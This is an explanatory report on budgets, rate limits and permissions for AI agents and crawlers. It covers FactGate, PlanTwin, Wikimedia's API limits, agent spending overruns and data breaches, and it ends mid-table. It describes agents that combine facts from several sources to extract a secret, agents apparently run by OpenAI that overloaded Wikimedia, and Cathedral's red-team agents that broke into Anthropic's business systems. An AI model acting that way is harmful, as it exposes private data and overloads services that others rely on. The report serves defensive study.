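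The rejected queries used common features of SQL, the standard database language, including "or" conditions, division and dates written in an ordinary SQL format. An agent that wrote 1 March in that format would fail on the question about train fares. Wu classifies 11 of the 18 rejections as gaps that more engineering could close and 6 as needing new accounting rules. In the remaining case, Claude had added prose to its query. Seven of the rejected queries failed because they used a function that FactGate's documentation wrongly listed as allowed. Correcting the documentation raised acceptance from 58 to 67 of 120 queries in a repeated test. Wu didn't check whether the accepted queries answered the questions correctly, and didn't let Claude rewrite the rejected ones.

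FactGate is less able to support complex analysis. It accepted none of the 22 queries in TPC-H, a standard test of analytical databases, and 2 of the 13 in the Star Schema Benchmark, which imitates business reporting.

Queries through FactGate took 21.8 to 144 times as long as the same queries sent directly to PostgreSQL. The highest ratio comes from a query that took less than a millisecond directly and 130 milliseconds through FactGate. Of the 16 kinds of query tested, 11 finished in under half a second, much less time than a language model takes to write a query. The slow queries draw on many facts. A three-row report based on 1.2 million facts took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.03. All measurements come from a single laptop.

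Sharing one ledger among helpers also creates a queue, because FactGate must record one answer before it can check whether the next fits the budget. One ledger could handle about 29 new queries a second. When 50 helpers sent queries at once, about one request in eight failed and had to be sent again.

FactGate works on a frozen copy of the data, not a live table, and counts each new copy as new data. A task approved after an overnight update therefore uses budget again for a salary that hasn't changed. More importantly for the data holder, separately approved tasks don't share ledgers, so a trainee with two approved tasks can obtain twice as much.

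### Weighting facts by how identifying they are

FactGate counts a home address and the name of an office as one unit each. A data holder would probably want the address to count for more. In *PLANTWIN*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a budget in which some disclosures count for more than others. The agent runs on the company's own computers but relies on a cloud-hosted model for planning.

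PlanTwin never shows the cloud model a file. Software on the company's side replaces each file with a short description, made up of fields such as its type, its role and how recent it is. The model plans with these descriptions and requests operations such as "compare these two documents", which a local gatekeeper carries out on the real files. Every field has a price:

| Field in the description | Price |
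|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.5 |
| Role, such as "payment module" | 2.0 |
| Each tag for what it contains | 1.0 |
| Each tag for what it can be used for | 0.5 |
| How recent it is | 0.5 |
| How sensitive it is | 1.0 |
| Each relation to another object | 3.0 |

Each object has its own budget, and the gatekeeper counts only newly disclosed fields against it. Fully describing a requirements document with three content tags and two use tags would take 8 units, and revealing one relation to another document would bring the total to 11. The gatekeeper withholds any field that would put the object over its budget.

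Yu and colleagues justify the budget with an experiment on descriptions released without a limit. An attacker who knew a lot about 15 candidate files tried to work out which one a description referred to. Guessing at random succeeded 6.6% of the time. Knowing the type alone raised this to 33.5%, the type and role together to 78.6%, and the content tags and sensitivity to 94.1%. With 30 candidates, an attacker given the full set of fields still identified the right file in more than 88% of trials.

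This shows that harmless-looking fields can identify a file in combination, but Yu and colleagues don't report the same attack with the budget switched on. The number of units assigned to the fields that matter most also looks low. Type and role together use 2.5 units, less than a single relation, yet they were enough to identify most of the files. Yu and colleagues chose the unit values by judgement and don't claim that a total of 8 units corresponds to any particular risk.

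They did measure how the budget affects the plans, scoring each plan from 0 to 1 by how closely its operations matched the expected ones. The average score was 0.513 with a quarter of the full budget, 0.639 with half, and 0.801 with three quarters, the same as with the full budget. Raising the budget to 150% of the full amount brought no improvement. Other runs with the full budget scored between 0.77 and 0.81, so small differences mean little, but the drop below three quarters is too large to be noise. A company could use a similar test to find the smallest budget that still gives good results.

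The budgets in that test were reset for each task. When they carried over through a session of 58 tasks, the average score hardly changed, at 0.767 compared with 0.773. But the score on coding tasks, which returned to the same objects repeatedly, fell from 0.753 to 0.520. By the end, the session had used up the budgets in all ten areas of work, and the gatekeeper had excluded eight objects entirely. A budget that is never refilled would eventually block useful work on any file that people keep coming back to, while one that is refilled would become a slow rate limit.

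### Ledgers of privacy loss

A data holder can also set a budget for privacy loss, measured by the epsilon of differential privacy. DProvDB, a research system by Zhang and He from 2023, keeps a running total for each analyst and adds noise to its answers. It also tracks how queries overlap, so a question that resembles an earlier one uses less of the analyst's budget. When Wu reran its published experiments, DProvDB answered up to 571 counting queries within a fixed budget, while a basic method that added fresh noise every time answered 35. As with FactGate, most of the gain comes from deducting less for information that the requester already has.

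Wu didn't rank the two systems, because they measure different things. FactGate gives exact answers until the budget runs out and then refuses. In a test that requested 30 different totals twice each, it answered 37 of the 60 requests, including 21 repeats that used none of the budget. DProvDB's answers become less accurate as the budget runs low. FactGate's exact ledger therefore suits an agent that has to quote Ana's expense claim correctly, while DProvDB's privacy-loss ledger suits one that reports averages across thousands of employees.

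Unlike a count of facts, a privacy-loss ledger also limits what can be inferred about any one person. However, FactGate's budget is easier to explain to the person who approves it, since most managers understand "at most 500 salaries" better than an epsilon of 1.

### Facts held by different agents

Each of these ledgers covers a single source of data. Suppose one agent at the company can match staff numbers to names, another knows which staff numbers bought certain medical products, and a third handles insurance claims. Each could give a few harmless answers and stay far below its budget, but someone who combined the answers might learn about an employee's health. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, calls this aggregation inference and notes that it can happen in ordinary work, without an attacker.

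Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested the problem in 119 invented scenarios. They divided information among several agents so that none of them could reveal the secret alone. Another agent then questioned them in turn and combined what it learned. Other scenarios required combining information in the same way for a harmless purpose, to show whether a defence also blocked legitimate work.

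When each agent judged requests using only its own data, agents based on Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro protected the secret in about a third of the sensitive scenarios, and those based on GPT-5 did so in 70%. Patil and colleagues then let the agents share their histories of questions and answers and vote on each request, which a single objection could block. With this change, agents based on each of the three models protected the secret in 86% to 90% of the sensitive scenarios. Between 66% and 70% of the harmless tasks still succeeded, slightly more than before.

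Sharing histories may explain only part of the improvement, because the voting agents also had a list of sensitive combinations that the agents in the basic test lacked. When a single agent had the list and its own history and voted several times on each request, it protected the secret in 81% to 97% of cases. It completed fewer harmless tasks than the group did, especially with the two weaker models, so sharing probably helped mainly by reducing how much legitimate work the agents blocked.

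The experimenters gave the questioning agent a correct plan for combining the facts. Real requesters would have to find one themselves, so the leaks in this experiment are close to a worst case for these models. All the models date from 2025, and GPT-5's much better result in the basic test suggests that newer models may notice more of these combinations without help.

Merging all the company's ledgers into one wouldn't solve the problem, because a handful of facts would use up very little of any budget large enough for normal work. The gateway would also need to know which facts are sensitive in combination. Patil and colleagues could list these combinations because they had invented the secrets, but a company with hundreds of tables would have to work them out itself, including those that involve information it doesn't hold.

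## How public data services limit automated queries

The company in the running example uses budgets to keep salaries and addresses from leaking. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, wants everyone to read its articles and gives away complete copies, so a disclosure budget would make no sense there. But in March 2026 it began to cap how fast programs could request data, because automated reading was putting enough load on its servers to slow the site down for people. Its engineers debate these limits in public, so the case also shows how limits affect a large and mixed population of real users, which the experiments on agents could not cover.

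### Why crawlers cost more than readers

Human readers tend to want the same pages at the same time. According to Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers*, Wikimedia caches popular pages in data centres near the people requesting them, and can serve them quickly and cheaply. A page that nobody has opened for a while has to come from the core data centre, which costs more. Crawlers, which are programs that follow a website's links and copy what they find, read in bulk, so they request obscure pages much more often than people do.

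Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, report that bots made 35% of page views but caused 65% of the most expensive traffic. If both figures cover the same kinds of request, a bot's page view caused, on average, about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's. The figures may cover different kinds of request, because crawlers also visited parts of the site that few readers see, such as the bug tracker and code review pages. Both figures are from 2025.

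Images and videos add to the load. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) describes a sharp rise in demand since the start of 2024, especially for the 144 million files on Wikimedia Commons, the Foundation's media library. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people watched a video of his debate with Ronald Reagan that pages loaded slowly for some users. Wikimedia can normally absorb such a surge, and it blames the slowdown on the extra load from crawlers.

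The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of the load a requester puts on a server. *Nakavo*, by Rami and Ionut, describes how their two-person company built a trip planner that fetched pictures from Wikimedia Commons. Wikimedia's servers started refusing its requests after about 150, although the company had spread them out to stay within what it believed was the hourly limit. The error message recommended thumbnails in standard sizes, which are usually cached. The company's program had been choosing the first image at least 800 pixels wide, which was sometimes the full-size original. The founders agreed to switch to thumbnails and later reported no further refusals, though they had little traffic by then.

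### Wikimedia's limits in 2026

An API is an interface through which programs request data. Under Wikimedia's robot policy of December 2025, a program that hadn't logged in could send its main API up to 5 requests a second, or 18,000 an hour. The limits that the Foundation began to enforce three months later are far lower for programs that stay anonymous. Tweed (2026), in *Add support for new global API limits*, gives the reason: about 33% of API requests came from unidentified sources, and the Foundation wanted to bring that share down. It therefore gave higher limits to requesters who identified themselves more reliably. MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits*, the official documentation, listed these tiers in March 2026:

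| How the requester identifies itself | Requests per hour |
|---|---|
| Network address only | 500 |
| A program that gives its name and contact details but doesn't log in | "Low" (no figure yet) |
| A web browser, not logged in | 1,000 |
| A web browser, logged in | "Medium" (no figure yet) |
| A bot that logs in | 10,000 |
| Bots approved by a wiki's volunteers, clients the Foundation knows, and tools on Wikimedia's own hosting service | "Very high" |

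A bot could get 20 times the lowest limit just by logging in. It can enter the top tier only if a person approves it or it moves to Wikimedia's own servers.

By early May, the Foundation had replaced its hourly limits with limits per minute to make traffic smoother, according to Wikipedia's *Tech news* (2026). Arias Mallo (2026), in *Wikipedia returning 429 for some images*, quotes one of the new limits from the official page in late April, 200 requests a minute for a browser that isn't logged in. That allows 12,000 requests an hour, twelve times the old limit of 1,000, but a browser that could previously send all 1,000 in one minute can now send only 200. The change makes sense if its purpose is to prevent sudden spikes. The limits were never meant to stop people from slowly copying the whole site, and anyone can download a complete copy.

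In March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that it was blocking or slowing about 25% of all automated requests, up to billions a day, because they came from crawlers that broke its rules. Nobody outside the Foundation can check how many of these requests were blocked or slowed by mistake. The Foundation expects the share to grow as its detection improves, so an increase wouldn't necessarily mean that crawlers were breaking the rules more often.

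Bot detection also affects basic traffic statistics. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation recorded a jump in visits in May and June 2025 and at first attributed it to people. After updating its bot detection, the Foundation concluded that much of the increase came from bots built to look human. Wikimedia can measure its server load directly, but it can only estimate the split between people and bots, and it's most likely to miss the bots that best imitate people.

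It is also hard to tell how much the new limits have achieved. The Foundation said in May that it had identified about 64% of automated API traffic, which leaves about 36% unidentified. The earlier figure was 33% unidentified, but that may be a share of all API requests, including those from browsers. A fair comparison would need the same measure from before and after the limits.

### How to choose the number

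Wikimedia's engineers consider how a cap of 5,000 API requests an hour would affect logged-in browser users in *API rate limits*, a task on their public tracker, Phabricator. The cap would affect fewer than 0.1% of these users, or about 20 people in any given hour. But these people are very active contributors who do important work for the site, often with scripts that send many requests during a single task. If they hit the cap, the site could break for them in confusing ways.

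Any cap based on typical use risks blocking legitimate work, because the heaviest users include both the worst abusers and the people who do the most work. The company could easily make this mistake with its budget of 200 queries per task. Even if only one employee in a thousand reached the limit, those employees might all be accountants closing the year's books.

One early proposal combined an hourly limit with a daily one, taking advantage of the fact that people stop to sleep and programs don't have to. Established users could make 100,000 requests an hour but only 240,000 a day. A contributor could therefore work at full speed for almost two and a half hours, while a scraper (a program that extracts data in bulk) running all day would average no more than 10,000 requests an hour.

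The engineers then defined an established user as an account at least seven days old with at least 1,000 edits across all of Wikimedia's sites. They put certain trusted groups in a higher tier that other people can ask to join. One participant objected that 1,000 edits was much too strict, arguing that few scrapers would open an account and make even 50 edits when they could switch network addresses instead, and that no private data would leak if a few did. The participant suggested starting with an easy requirement and tightening it if necessary.

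An engineer replied that a scraper has to make the edits only once, whereas switching addresses is a continuing expense. Wikimedia also has so many wikis that a scraper could reach 1,000 edits by making about one on each, which is easy to automate and unlikely to attract attention. So the threshold may be too high for newcomers and still not guarantee that a human has looked at the account. The engineer also pointed out that volunteers routinely check edits, while nobody notices excessive API use until something breaks.

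The engineer expected the lower limit to affect less than 0.01% of new users and argued that the acceptable number couldn't be zero, since some of the affected accounts would be scrapers. Edit counts are also a poor signal for some legitimate users, such as a university research project that may need a huge number of requests but has never edited an article. Such a project has to ask for an exception.

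The first limits caused trouble for contributors almost immediately. Piotr Gackowski, who had made more than 100,000 edits a month for three years, reported that two tools for describing images on Commons had effectively stopped working. Kinzler (2026), the engineer who announced the limits, answered that Wikimedia couldn't distinguish such tools from commercial scrapers, and that the tools would have to make their users log in or move to Wikimedia's own hosting. Gackowski got no extra allowance for his editing record because the tools sent their requests anonymously.

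Several other reports describe different ways for a limit to go wrong:

- A user who reached the limit on Abstract Wikipedia, a project for articles that can appear in many languages, lost every feature that depends on the API on all of Wikimedia's sites. This included the discussion tool they would have used to ask for help, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.
- A company that keeps a copy of Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, put its name and contact details on each request as the policy required. It told Wikimedia Phabricator that its steady traffic had been running into refusals since around the end of 2025 anyway.
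- Arias Mallo, who reported the problem for a small web browser called Dillo, found that it couldn't load seven images on a single Wikipedia page. Firefox loaded them all.

The first of these failures results from a deliberate choice, described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Epic*, the design notes for the system, to keep one request count per user across all sites and services. Otherwise, a scraper could multiply its allowance by spreading requests over hundreds of sites, just as an agent can by starting helpers with their own budgets. After the complaint, an engineer drafted a separate policy for Abstract Wikipedia.

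Individual complaints can't show how common these problems are. The Foundation said in May that it didn't expect the limits to affect community users, but people who give up on a tool without filing a report aren't counted.

### Making expensive requests count for more

Wikimedia's design notes also propose weighting requests by the server time they use. A request served from the cache doesn't count. Any other request uses a small part of the allowance when it arrives, and more when the response is sent, depending on how long the server took. A query that keeps the server busy for five seconds would use far more of the allowance than one that takes a hundredth of a second.

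The drawback is that nobody knows how much of the server's resources a query will use until the server has run it. A requester could send many slow queries at once, and all of them would start before the system deducted most of what they used.

Crossref, a non-profit organisation that keeps records of scholarly publications, estimates the cost in advance from the type of request. Looking up one article by its identifier takes little work, while a search with several filters takes much more. Crossref's *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) sets out the limits that took effect on 21 July:

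| Type of request | Without an email address | With an email address |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 5 a second | 10 a second |
| A list of records | 1 a second | 3 a second |

Crossref had wanted to do this earlier, but its system couldn't yet distinguish types of request, so it first applied the same rate to both, according to its *Updates to REST API rate limits*. It also limited each user to one running request at a time, or five if they provided an email address. A cap like this would also help with the problem in Wikimedia's design, because slow queries can't pile up if a requester has to wait for one answer before sending the next query.

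Sorting requests into two types is crude, since some searches are much harder to run than others, but developers can understand it and plan around it. It also does little to slow bulk copying. If each list contains 100 records, requesting one list a second returns 20 times as many records as five single look-ups a second. This isn't a problem for Crossref, which wants people to have the data.

Since July, Crossref has also counted requests by email address, to stop heavy users from evading the limits by spreading requests across several network addresses. It doesn't check that an email address is real, though it may block someone who keeps using addresses that don't work. The change can also affect honest users, because members of a research group that uses one default email address now share a single allowance.

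### Libraries and museums

A library catalogue is especially vulnerable to crawlers because each combination of filters produces a separate page of results. A catalogue with 20 on/off filters has 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. A person might open three or four of these pages, but a crawler that follows every link will try to open them all. Hardly any will be cached, so the catalogue has to run a new search for almost every one. The crawler's operator may only want the data, but the effect is the same as a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a server with requests until nobody else can use it.

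Canadian news coverage suggests that bots are still disrupting library sites. *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* (Maimann, 2026) reported in November that bots were slowing or crashing sites meant for students, researchers and the public.

In 2026, Caitlin McDonald, Morgan Currie and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh studied the effects of automated traffic with 115 people and organisations from the cultural heritage sector. Their white paper, *Re:Commons*, describes strain on institutions' systems that was sometimes comparable to a cyberattack, according to the Museums Association. Participants called the traffic "overwhelming" and "intense". Institutions spent more on engineers and hosting while their budgets were shrinking, and they were losing human visitors, who could now get answers from tools such as ChatGPT. These accounts are good evidence of the disruption,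 but they can't establish which companies sent the traffic or why.

McDonald and colleagues found faults in every defence that institutions had tried. More powerful servers help only those who can afford to keep upgrading. Blocking or rate-limiting network addresses is "blunt and error-prone". Commercial firewall services sit between the public and the collection, so a museum that adopts one depends on another private company. Crawlers also adapt, so a defence that works today may not work in a few months.

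The white paper also warns that these defences are "quietly creating new enclosures", meaning that institutions founded to share their collections are starting to restrict access to them. Many participants were willing to share data with AI companies but put up barriers because the traffic was unsustainable and the companies weren't talking to them.

Others besides AI companies lose access when this happens. Tori Noble pointed out in Techdirt in June 2026 that journalists and researchers use automated tools to investigate discrimination and find security flaws, and that the Internet Archive uses them to preserve old versions of websites. A small research project is also less able than a large company to negotiate an exception or pay for another form of access.

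### Training crawlers and agents that read for someone

Most of the public argument concerns crawlers that collect material for training language models. These crawlers collect as much text as possible, and it rarely matters if the text is a month old, so a downloadable copy of the whole site would usually serve them just as well. An agent that looks something up to answer a person's question needs only a few pages, but it needs the current versions immediately. IBM's *Can humans and bots share the Internet?* makes this point about voice assistants and AI search engines, which need constant access to up-to-date information. A monthly download wouldn't be current enough for them.

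Limits also affect an assistant differently depending on whether its queries come from the developer's account or from readers' browsers. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions an hour and makes ten look-ups for each, roughly the number of database queries that agents made per question in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. If the developer sends them all through one logged-in account, the 10,000 look-ups an hour use up Wikimedia's entire March limit for a logged-in bot. If each reader's browser sends its own, no reader comes near the limit, although the total load on Wikimedia is the same.

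Bots account for 65% of Wikimedia's expensive traffic, and Wikimedia turned away 25% of automated requests, but both figures cover bots in general. The Foundation reasonably links the growth to AI training based on its timing and what the crawlers copy, but a server log records only what a program requested and how it identified itself. Petrillo and Müller note that anyone can pretend to be a particular company's bot. They also found that large companies don't always know what their own staff are collecting, and that several teams may copy the same data.

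In an investigation published in October 2026, *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects*, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that agents it believes OpenAI was running sent millions of API requests and crawled millions of pages, mostly on Wikidata and Commons. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people run complicated searches over Wikidata's facts. The Foundation says this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May. These agents put the same kind of load on the site as a bulk crawler.

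Tracing the activity to OpenAI took a special investigation, and the Foundation stressed how difficult that was. The Foundation asked AI companies to run their systems so that small website owners can at least recognise them and decide how to deal with them.

### Identification and privacy

Wikimedia's main remedy is to offer higher limits to clients that identify themselves better. It doesn't have to judge anyone's motives, and it can warn an identified bot that misbehaves before blocking it.

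Developers objected to the work involved. Volunteer Sohom Datta argued on the mailing list Wikitech-l (2026) that adding a modern login system to a home-made bot is a considerable burden. Getting a wiki's approval for a bot can take a month or more of discussion, and somebody who just wants to analyse recent edits might give up. The Foundation replied that older login methods would still work if the bot also sent cookies, and that bots on its own hosting service would be exempt from the limits.

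The exemption quickly attracted users. OpenRefine's *Wikidata reconciliation service changes / Wikimedia rate limits* describes how the operator of one service sent all its traffic to Wikimedia's hosting after the limits arrived. The service matches records from OpenRefine, a tool for cleaning up messy data, against Wikidata. It had run on a private server, set up as a backup when Wikimedia's hosting was unreliable. The move solved the immediate problem but made an independent project more dependent on the data holder.

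Wikimedia relies more on trust inside the hosting service. All anonymous requests from there appeared to come from the same network address and would have shared a single allowance, so engineers decided to count them by the name each program gives. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, this assumes that nobody on the service would invent random names. That is a reasonable assumption about volunteers with hosting accounts, but it would be a bad one about the public internet.

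Logging in also makes requests harder to serve from the cache, so until 2026 the robot policy advised bots not to log in. Tweed acknowledges that the new rules reverse this advice, though the Foundation doesn't expect much effect at current levels of use.

The main drawback of requiring human readers to identify themselves is the loss of privacy. People look up illnesses, religions and banned books on Wikipedia, and many would reasonably not want those searches linked to an account. Limiting queries by network address avoids this, but according to the design notes, a university campus or the customers of an internet provider may share a few addresses, especially in poorer countries. A strict limit would then block thousands of readers because of one crawler.

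### Crawlers on home connections

Limits on network addresses are also easy to get around. Websites could once block the data centres that crawlers ran from. The Foundation says crawler operators responded by renting residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary people's home and mobile connections. These networks can include hundreds of millions of addresses.

With 20,000 such addresses, a crawler could make 10 million API requests an hour while keeping each address within the March limit of 500. Blocking the addresses would also block the households they belong to. The Foundation concludes that a website can do little about this without identifying human users in some way, and it believes these networks are the most likely reason so many sites now ask visitors to prove they are human.

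Wikimedia is adopting hCaptcha, an outside bot-detection service, for at least some kinds of activity. In May 2026, Wikipedia's technical newsletter announced that hCaptcha would come to all of its wikis within weeks, after a trial in which it deterred some bad-faith automated activity. The newsletter says the implementation includes privacy protections, but Wikimedia will still rely on another company, the kind of dependence that McDonald and colleagues warned about.

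### Charging for heavy use

The Foundation's slogan is that its content is free but its infrastructure is not. Companies that want large volumes of data can pay for Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial service with technical support and reliability guarantees. In June 2026, its listed prices started at $0.01 per article requested, $5 per gigabyte for daily copies of whole projects, and $100,000 a year for a live stream of every change. Monthly copies were free. That same month, Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026) announced that the free allowance for single articles would rise from 5,000 to 50,000 requests a month.

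Datta called it a clear line that contributors should never have to pay for data they had spent hours curating. The Foundation answered that it wasn't asking them to, and that people whose work supports its mission could request free access. Its position is easier to defend than a paywall would be, because the fee covers delivery and the articles remain under free licences. But someone has to decide who qualifies for free access, and a newcomer without contacts may find it harder to prove their case than an established organisation.

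Wikimedia Enterprise names several of the largest AI developers as customers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral. OpenAI isn't on the list, though the list may not be complete.

Wikimedia Enterprise has to compete with free access. At the starting price, a million articles would cost about $10,000, but under the March limit a logged-in bot could have made a million API requests for free in 100 hours. A large company may pay anyway for support and guarantees. A startup willing to break the rules could rent home connections and disguise its crawler, so it would find Enterprise attractive only if Wikimedia's detection made that more expensive than a subscription.

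## Incidents and surveys of agents in use

Crawlers that overload Wikimedia's servers cost Wikimedia money, whereas an agent that runs out of control inside an organisation spends its own user's money. Users often complain publicly when this happens. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 such overruns from 2023 to 2026. Records like these include failures that nobody had thought to test for in an experiment.

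### Sixty-three budget overruns

Khan searched the public fault reports of 21 open-source projects for building or running agents, using terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of the 167 candidates. In 63 of the 110, a user described an actual overrun. In most of the other 47, developers admitted that their software lacked a working spending limit, or users asked for one.

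A second person classified the reports independently and usually agreed with Khan about which ones were real overruns. The two agreed much less about causes, so the counts by cause are approximate. Those counts also cover all 110 reports, not only the 63.

| Main cause | Reports | Limit suited to it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps repeating a failed step | 27 | A cap on attempts or on spending per task |
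| Cost figures are missing or wrong | 22 | A spending cap at the model provider, which keeps its own records |
| The text sent with each call keeps growing | 13 | A cap on the size of each call |
| Stored data grows out of proportion | 13 | A cap on storage |
| The software has no working budget | 12 | Any hard cap |
| Helpers multiply the spending | 11 | One budget shared by all helpers |
| The software silently ignores a setting | 6 | A check outside that software, such as at a gateway |
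| Images or other media inflate a call | 6 | A size check before the call |

Khan argues that a hard cap on total spending would limit the damage from all eight causes if the cost estimates it relies on are sound. The narrower limits in the right-hand column are inferences from the causes. Khan's experiments covered only repeated steps and helpers.

The reported losses are modest, the largest being about $2,150 for a single user. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because it got stuck in a loop while compressing its own working history. Some failures took only one call, so a cap on the number of calls would not have prevented them. In one, an image encoded as text came to 254,201 tokens (the units of text that providers bill for), 31 times what the model could accept.

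### Why the check has to come first

If an agent gets stuck at 6 p.m. on Friday and makes one five-cent call every ten seconds, it will have made 22,320 calls and spent $1,116 by 8 a.m. on Monday. The company's rate limit of 5 requests a second would not stop it, because its call rate is far below that. An alert at $20 would go out after 67 minutes, but it would save no money if nobody read it until Monday. A hard cap of $20 would stop the agent after the same 67 minutes, even if nobody was watching.

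A hard cap needs an estimate of each call's cost before the call goes out. Let B be the budget, s the amount already spent, r the amount reserved for calls still running and e the most the next call could cost. The system allows the call only if

s + r + e ≤ B.

It then reserves e, and replaces the reservation with the actual cost when the call finishes.

In one of Khan's tests, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 kept retrying a task under a two-cent cap. Five existing tools exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while the reservation-based method never did. Three of the tools counted steps or turns instead of money. The other two tracked money but checked it only after each call, so they didn't block the call that exceeded the cap. Because the 30 runs were nearly identical, they show how each tool works but provide little evidence of how often overruns happen.

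Helpers that share a budget can also exceed it by acting at the same time. Khan gave three helpers a shared budget of 60 units, and each needed to make a call that would use 23. All three checked the budget before any of them had recorded its use, so all three made their calls and together used 69 units. This happened in all 30 trials. When the software reserved 31 units per call and handled one reservation at a time, it admitted only the first helper, because two reservations would have come to 62. This kept use within the budget, but it also turned away a second helper whose call would have fitted.

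Cautious estimates therefore leave some of the budget unspent. In a trial with 40 tasks and a cap of five cents, Khan's software completed 22 tasks and refused 18, although it had spent only 4.04 cents. Estimates can also be too low. Some models generate hidden reasoning that the provider bills for, and a reservation based on the visible answer doesn't cover it. The software also can't detect when a provider under-reports usage. When Khan simulated a provider that reported half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap.

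The same timing matters for data. A company can usually absorb the cost of one extra call, but a single query over the limit could return the whole staff table. FactGate avoids this by withholding each answer until it has updated its ledgers.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Khan's catalogue records amounts of money but not what the agents read. One of the better-documented cases about data involves Salesloft Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Drift connected to its customers' Salesforce systems, which hold sales and support records, and Salesloft stored the OAuth tokens for those connections.

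Intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client briefing from the law firm McDermott. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the case, places the thefts from customers between 8 and 18 August. The thieves queried support cases, customer accounts, user records and sales opportunities, then searched the copied data for passwords and access keys. They also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen said over 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

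Cloudflare, which had used Drift to let website visitors contact it, was one of the victims of the theft (Cloudflare, 2025). The intruder first logged in on 12 August, then listed the kinds of record in the system, counted some of the records and looked up the request limits. On 17 August, the intruder used a bulk export to copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases, without attachments, in just over three minutes. Cloudflare doesn't give the number of cases. Customers had pasted credentials into some of them. Cloudflare found and replaced 104 of its own API tokens, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

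The scope was much too broad for the job. A chatbot that passes on visitors' messages may need to look up a contact or open a case, but it's hard to see why it would need the text of all past cases.

Token expiry was also weak. If the intruders had the tokens by the end of June, those tokens still worked more than five weeks later. Shortening the life of access tokens wouldn't have been enough if the intruders also held refresh tokens, and Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both kinds on 20 August. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its Salesforce connections every week. That makes old tokens useless, but the intruder needed less than five days in Cloudflare's system, so someone with a freshly stolen token could still do the same damage.

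Salesforce had request limits, and the intruder checked them before the export. Cloudflare's timeline lists fewer than 20 requests to Salesforce over the whole period, so even a cap of 30 queries might not have prevented the theft. A cap on records, set to the number a chatbot reads in a normal day, probably would have prevented it.

Warnings arrived too late to help. Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out that Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't mention the token theft. Cloudflare heard about the problem on 23 August, six days after the export.

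### An employee who allowed everything

Sometimes the data holder doesn't know it has granted access. Vercel (2026), which hosts websites and applications, traced a break-in that spring to Context.ai, an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but according to Context.ai's *Security Update*, the employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings apparently let a single employee do.

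An intruder stole a token from Context.ai, used it to take over the employee's Google account, and from there reached Vercel's systems. The intruder then decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs. Vercel says these variables were classed as non-sensitive. Trend Micro lists one customer's report that OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, but that report is the only source for the claim.

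The most obvious missing limit is on the access employees may grant to outside applications. Token expiry might also have helped, because the break-in at Context.ai happened in March and the company didn't recognise until April that the intruder had probably taken tokens. It's harder to judge whether a volume limit would have helped, since Trend Micro lists the number of affected customer projects as undisclosed.

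### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

In the Drift and Vercel cases, intruders used the access that people had given the AI products, and the products themselves didn't misbehave. In October 2026, the intruders were AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral under a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find weaknesses.

According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers tried to break into Anthropic for several days without success. Cathedral's AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer information, and workplace messages on Slack.

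Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral hadn't reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

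The two companies disagree about how serious this was and whether Cathedral followed the rules. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report, Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, but described connections to third-party applications as an industry-wide problem.

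These accounts omit the amount of data the agents read, the permissions of the business software, and how long its credentials lasted. The range of data within reach suggests that its permissions were broad, but doesn't show which limit failed.

### How agents ask users for permission

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined how agents present the decision about what they can read. They compared 21 proposed permission systems, including MiniScope and AC4A, and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Gifts from Microsoft and a grant from the US National Science Foundation funded the work.

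The proposals vary in how much control they give users. Five predict the permissions from the request or its context and offer no way to set them. Six accept rules in ordinary language, and five offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" or "never". Twelve have some enforcement that doesn't leave the decision to a language model. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those, including MiniScope, allow it only between sessions.

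The commercial agents worked like this:

| Agent | What the user could set | How long it lasted | Who approved an action |
|---|---|---|---|
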